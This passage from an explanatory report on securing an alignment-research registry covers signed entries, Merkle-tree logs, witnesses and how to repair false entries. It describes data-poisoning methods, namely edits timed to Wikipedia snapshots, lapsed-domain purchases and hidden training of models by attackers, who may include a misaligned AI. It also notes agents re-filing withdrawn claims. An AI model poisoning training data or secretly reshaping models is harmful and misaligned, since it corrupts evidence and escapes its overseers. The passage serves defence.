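These measures would let in more bad entries, and a low bar could bring back the flood that the limits were meant to prevent. Strict rules are therefore best applied when an entry starts to influence other people's work. An unpopular claim with little evidence can appear in the registry as a lead, but any claim, popular or not, should need a replication before it changes the advice that agents receive.

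## Keeping a record of changes and repairing damage

Admission checks cover an entry only as it stood when a curator admitted it. If someone changes "36 of 400" to "364 of 400" a month later, readers will still see the evidence grade assigned to the original version. A registry therefore needs a record of changes that nobody can rewrite without being noticed, and a way to trace the damage when a false entry gets through.

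### Signatures and version history

A digital signature ties an entry to the holder of a secret key. The contributor's software uses the key and the entry's text to produce a short code, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the code fits the text. If R-17 signed entry 0412, changing a single digit in it would make the check fail. Curators should also sign whenever they admit, grade or edit an entry, so that readers can see who made each decision.

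A signature shows only which key was used, so if an attacker steals R-17's key, false entries signed with it will pass the check. The registry needs a way to cancel a stolen key and list everything signed with it since the theft.

Signatures also can't show that an entry is missing. A version history shows more because it keeps every earlier version with its date and editor. But the history is usually stored on the registry's own server, where an administrator or an intruder could delete entry 0412 and its history together.

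### How a hash tree exposes a change

An *append-only log* is a record that people can add to, but in which nobody can change or remove an item unnoticed. It relies on hash functions, which turn a text of any length into a short code of fixed length. Changing one character produces a completely different code, and there is no known practical way to find two texts with the same code.

A *hash tree*, or Merkle tree, combines the hashes of all the entries into a single hash called the root. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling (2021), in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, define the root of a single entry $d$ as $H(0 \,\|\, d)$, where $H$ is the hash function and $\|$ means "joined to". For a list of $n$ entries, let $k$ be the largest power of two smaller than $n$. Then

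$$\text{root}(n \text{ entries}) = H\big(1 \,\|\, \text{root}(\text{first } k) \,\|\, \text{root}(\text{other } n-k)\big).$$

The 0 and 1 stop anyone from passing off a pair of hashes as an entry.

The 1,600 entries of the example registry split into blocks of 1,024 and 576, and the 576 split into 512 and 64. A reader who has the root can check that entry 0412 belongs to the registry as follows:

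1. The reader computes the hash of entry 0412.
2. The registry supplies the hash of its neighbour, entry 0411. The reader joins the two hashes and hashes the result, which now covers two entries.
3. The registry supplies the hash that covers entries 0409 and 0410, and the reader combines it with the previous result to cover four entries.
4. Each further hash doubles the number of entries covered. After ten supplied hashes, the result covers the first 1,024 entries.
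5. The eleventh supplied hash covers the other 576. The reader combines it with the previous result and compares the answer with the root.

The proof takes 11 hashes, or 352 bytes with the common SHA-256 function, and the reader doesn't need to download the other 1,599 entries. Proofs for the first 1,536 entries take 11 hashes each, and those for the newest 64 take only eight. Doubling the log to 3,200 entries would add one hash to the longest proofs.

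A second kind of proof shows that nobody has changed the older entries. Suppose a reader saved the root when the registry had 1,536 entries. The registry now supplies three hashes, for blocks of 1,024, 512 and 64 entries. The first two must combine to give the saved root, and all three the new one. If someone had altered entry 0412 since the reader saved the root, the registry could not supply hashes that pass both tests.

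Corrections enter the log as new items, so the log grows faster than the registry. Curators should also log changes to status, grades and ranking rules, because a log of text edits alone would miss entry 0412 moving from third place to thirtieth. A registry that may have to remove personal or hazardous information can log only the hash of each entry and store the text separately. If curators then delete the text, the hash still shows that an entry existed.

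### What happened with web certificates

The best-known working example is Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. Organisations called certificate authorities issue these certificates. In 2011, hackers used the keys of a Dutch authority, DigiNotar, to issue hundreds of false ones, and the logs were created in response. The system has been running since 2013 (McPherrin, 2025, *Reflections on a Year of Sunlight*). Many browsers now reject a certificate unless it comes with evidence that at least two logs have recorded it. Website owners can search the logs for certificates that nobody at the site requested.

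The logs can't stop an authority from issuing a false certificate, and they expose one only if somebody checks them. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) describes how a Croatian authority, Fina, issued 12 certificates for a Cloudflare internet address without permission between February 2024 and August 2025. Fina said it had made a mistake during internal testing, and Cloudflare found no evidence of misuse. The certificates were in public logs, but Cloudflare noticed them only in September 2025, after outsiders pointed them out.

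Cloudflare runs a service that alerts its customers to this problem, but the service did not cover certificates for IP addresses, and Cloudflare had not switched on alerts for all its own sites because there were too many to review. A registry that alerts every curator to every change would probably also send too many alerts to review. It would do better to alert only the contributor of the changed entry and the few people who work on that method.

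Cloudflare was also lucky that Fina had logged the certificates, because most programs that use such addresses don't require logging. A registry could enforce logging by having its search program return only entries that come with valid proof that they were logged. Web engineers are moving in this direction. *Merkle Tree Certificates* (Benjamin, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) proposes a certificate with public logging built in, and Google plans to launch a system based on this design in 2027, according to Feisty Duck's *Web PKI Reimagined with Merkle Tree Certificates* (2026).

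Operators also shut logs down. Aas (2025) announced in *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs* that Let's Encrypt, a large certificate authority, planned to shut down its older logs in February 2026 and keep only a newer type that is cheaper to run. A registry's record may need to outlast the software or organisation behind it, so other institutions should hold complete copies.

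### Comparing what different readers see

A dishonest operator could keep two logs, showing the true one to curators and an altered one to an AI company. Each log would pass its own tests. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol does not prevent this.

The usual remedy is to have outside organisations act as witnesses. *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?*, from transparency.dev, explains that a witness signs a new root only after checking that it extends the last root the witness signed. One honest witness is enough to catch a rewritten history, but catching two parallel logs takes several.

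Suppose there are five witnesses, one of them dishonest, and readers accept any root with three signatures. The operator could show each log to a different pair of honest witnesses and have the dishonest one sign both, giving each log three signatures. If readers required four, the two logs would need eight signatures in total, but the honest witnesses could supply only four and the dishonest one two, so at least one log would fail. However, requiring four signatures might leave readers with no valid root if an honest witness went offline.

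Witnesses need separate operators as well as separate machines. The network that transparency.dev describes has 15 devices held by different custodians, but one team is responsible for them all. Software can also miscount logs. Docker Scout's *CVE-2026-49834* describes a flaw in which a program meant to require several independent logs could count one compromised log several times.

Signatures, logs and witnesses can prove which key signed an entry, what the entry said and roughly when, but not that the entry is true. Witnesses don't look at the contents. If R-17 ran a broken experiment, the log would preserve the false result unchanged, and the valid signatures might make it look more credible than it is. A log also can't reveal results that nobody submitted.

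### Edits timed to a snapshot

Companies that train models often use a periodic copy of a website, known as a snapshot, instead of the live version. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) showed in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* how an attacker could have exploited this on Wikipedia. At the time, Wikipedia copied its English edition on the 1st and 20th of each month. A program went through the articles in a predictable order over nearly a day, so an attacker could estimate when it would reach a given article and insert a false statement just before then. Editors might remove the statement within hours, but the snapshot would keep it permanently.

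The researchers used past edits, without making any themselves, to predict when the program would copy each article, usually to within about 30 minutes. They also found that about 32% of reversals took more than an hour. From this they estimated that an attacker could have put false text into the snapshot for 6.5% of English articles. Of 35 other language editions, 22 were more vulnerable. A real attack on that scale would run into Wikipedia's limits on editing, but someone attacking an alignment registry might need to change only one entry.

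Carlini and colleagues recommended two defences to Wikipedia. One was to copy articles in random order. If copying takes 24 hours and editors need an average of 2.5 hours to catch a bad edit, an attacker who can't predict the order would fail about 90% of the time. The other was to delay releasing each snapshot and apply corrections made in the meantime. On the English Wikipedia, editors reverse about 50% of bad edits within five minutes and 90% within a day, so waiting a day would leave a fifth as many in the snapshot as waiting five minutes.

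Copying entries in random order would do little to protect the example registry because a program can copy all 1,600 in seconds. Taking the snapshot on a random day would help more, but delaying its release is the better defence. The delay should probably be longer than a day, since a registry has far fewer readers than Wikipedia to spot mistakes. During the delay, only trusted curators should be able to change the snapshot. Otherwise, an attacker could use the time to delete sound entries. Neither randomising nor delaying the snapshot works against an edit that nobody notices, and Carlini and colleagues warn that attackers could choose rarely watched pages.

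Links to outside files create a similar weakness. Some image datasets are lists of web addresses, and anyone can buy an address after its owner stops paying for it. An attacker could have gained control of 0.01% of the images in either of two large datasets for $60. If the university behind entry 0412 let its web address lapse, a buyer could replace the raw transcripts.

Putting a hash of each file in the signed entry would expose the change, but it would also raise many false alarms. In one dataset, 1.8 million of the 2.9 million original images still online in 2023 no longer matched their original hashes. Harmless changes such as resizing can cause a mismatch. The registry should therefore keep its own copies of important files.

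### Tracking what goes into training

Curators can correct a false registry entry, but they may not know which models were trained on it. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) proposes that AI companies keep a tamper-proof record of all the data used to train a model. This rough research note is mainly about attackers who secretly train a model to serve a particular person or group. The attacker could be a foreign power, an employee or a misaligned AI system.

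Forethought's strongest plan combines the record with audits of the trained model and controls that stop anyone from swapping out a widely used model. The note's author suspects that leading AI companies currently have only the audits.

The record would make it much harder to train a model on data that nobody knows about. A company could filter out suspicious data before training, or save everything and use it to guide later audits. For a registry, the main benefit would come after a correction, when a company could look up whether a model had trained on the false version of entry 0412 instead of guessing from the dates.

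However, a complete record of the training data doesn't show which parts are false. The note also warns that an attacker with access to a partly trained model might create data that looks innocent but changes the model's behaviour. Its author thinks companies will probably have this kind of tracking by the time such attacks could be catastrophic, but puts slightly more weight on research into defences that work without it, in case very capable AI arrives first.

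### Repairing the damage

Suppose that a reader questions entry 1187, the one with the swapped table. The registry should respond in this order:

1. Detect the problem. The first sign might be a failed replication, a reader's report, a broken signature or a warning from the provenance audit.
2. Mark the entry as disputed and give the reason. The program that advises research agents should stop using it for recommendations.
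3. Find the entries that relied on it.
4. Re-examine entry 1187 and those that relied on it. For each one, a curator takes out the disputed result and checks whether the conclusion still holds.
5. Notify the contributors of those entries, everyone who retrieved entry 1187, and the organisations that hold copies of the registry.
6. If the entry is false, change its status to "withdrawn" and keep it visible, with the date, the reason and a link to the correct result.

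The dispute label should come before the full investigation because investigations can be slow. In medicine, *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the median time from a complaint about a trial to the journal's first correction is about 22 months. Detection can also be slow. On the German wiki, agents' edits began more than three months before the public report.

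Keeping a withdrawn entry visible lets people who used it find out what was wrong and makes it harder for someone to file the same claim again. But a language model that retrieves the old text might still rely on it, so the search program should return the withdrawal notice first and show the original claim only on request.

### Finding what relied on an entry

The third step is quick if every entry lists the earlier entries on which it relies. Suppose that three entries rely on entry 1187, three others rely on each of those, and none of them overlap. Two steps of links lead to

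$$3 + 3^2 = 12$$

entries to recheck. Without links, any of the 1,600 could be affected. At two hours per entry, the links reduce the work from 400 eight-hour days to three.

Following the links further soon becomes impractical, since three steps lead to 39 entries and six lead to 1,092. A curator can limit the work by following links only from entries whose conclusions change. If about 21% of them change, as in the medical study below, the expected number of rechecks is

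$$\frac{3}{1 - 3 \times 0.206} \approx 8.$$

If more than a third changed, the number would keep growing until the curator ran out of entries.

Links must distinguish entries that use a result from those that only mention it. Medical papers rarely make this distinction in a form that a program can read. Xu and colleagues had to work through 82,398 citations of retracted trials to find 847 reviews that had used the data. Registry software could record the distinction automatically. Research agents in Wang's experiment already had to mark each failure record as adopted or rejected, and these marks could serve as links.

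A false dead end is harder to trace because its main effect is work that nobody does. If a team reads entry 1187 and drops its plan to test a monitor, the registry may have no later entry to recheck. Its operators would need a record of who retrieved the entry so that they could tell those teams to reconsider. That record would reveal what each team is considering working on, so the operators should restrict access to it and delete it after a set period.

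### How slowly medicine repairs its evidence

The VITALITY study by Xu and colleagues shows what can happen when a field has no such links. They started with 1,330 retracted clinical trials and searched for meta-analyses, which pool the results of several trials. Of the retracted trials, 312 had been included in a total of 847 reviews. The researchers then recalculated 3,902 meta-analyses without the retracted trials.

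| Change after removing the retracted trials | Share of meta-analyses |
|---|---|
| Direction of the effect reversed | 8.4% |
| Statistical significance changed | 16.0% |
| Both of these | 3.9% |
| Size of the effect changed by more than half | 15.7% |

Evidence from 68 reviews whose results changed substantially had gone into 157 clinical guidelines, though not all of those guidelines necessarily gave bad advice. For example, one review had found a clear difference between two anti-nausea drugs across 19 trials. Removing the retracted trials left only three, and the difference was no longer clear, but a guideline that cited the review had not used that result.

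Removing a sound trial can also change a meta-analysis, so the table probably overstates the effect of false data. Trials retracted for reasons other than data problems had almost the same effect on direction and significance as those with data problems. Small meta-analyses were more vulnerable. The odds of a reversed result were 2.6 times as high for those with ten trials as for those with 20 or more. This is a concern for a registry, where a narrow question may have only two or three entries.

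Half of the retractions came more than 21 months after publication, and a quarter came after more than seven years. Checking for retractions while writing a review would have helped with only the 38% of reviews published after at least one of their trials had been retracted. In a separate study of 50 reviews in leading medical journals, summarised by the French research centre CRESS, 74% came out before the retraction. A registry therefore has to notify people who have already used an entry, as well as warn new readers.

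These studies cover only trials that journals eventually retracted. *Beyond retractions*, a commentary on VITALITY, argues that such trials are a small part of the problem. A registry with excellent repair procedures could likewise retain most of its false entries because nobody has questioned them.

### Models that have already learned the claim

Withdrawing entry 1187 doesn't change a model already trained on it. Small amounts of false data can have a lasting effect. Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 images, 0.00025% of an image model's training data, and the trained model misclassified a chosen image 60% of the time. One false sentence in a registry would probably have much less influence, unless blog posts and other entries repeated it.

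A company can test for the problem by asking the model about linear probes in several ways without letting it search the registry. If the model repeats the false claim, the company can give it the withdrawal notice whenever someone asks about the subject, or retrain it on corrected data. Giving it the notice is cheaper, but the model may repeat the old claim when the notice is missing. Retraining may fail if the new data include copies of the claim from elsewhere.

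Until then, an agent built on the model can put the false claim back into the registry. It might file the claim again as if it were new, or approve an entry that curators are trying to recheck. Curators should check when a model was trained before using it to re-examine such entries, and rely on rerun experiments where they can.

### False requests to withdraw an entry

An attacker can also use the repair process to discredit a sound entry. For instance, the seller of a linear probe might report entry 0412 as fraudulent. If the registry immediately withdrew any entry that received a complaint, this would be easier than filing a false entry, because the seller would not have to invent an experiment.

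Dependency links can make the attack worse. If the registry marks an entry and everything within two steps of it as disputed, one false request affects 13 entries. Ten requests aimed at unrelated entries could affect 130, or about 8% of the example registry. An attacker could affect the most entries by targeting those that many others rely on.

The registry can still act quickly if the first response is mild and easy to reverse. It should require each complaint to include a signature, a declaration of interests and specific evidence, such as a number that does not match the logs. Once a curator confirms that the evidence exists, the entry gets the "disputed" label but keeps its status. Entries that rely on it should get a label only if the curator finds the complaint convincing. The label should expire after 30 days unless a curator renews it and gives a reason, so that an attacker can't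 keep an entry under suspicion indefinitely.

Withdrawing an entry should require evidence as strong as the evidence supporting it. If a separate team replicated the original result, one other team's unexplained failure to replicate it would justify changing the status to "open" but not withdrawing the entry. Withdrawal requests from the original contributor also need checking, because an attacker may have stolen the contributor's key, or an employer may want an embarrassing result removed. The log should record rejected requests too, so that curators can spot someone who keeps filing them against the same line of research.
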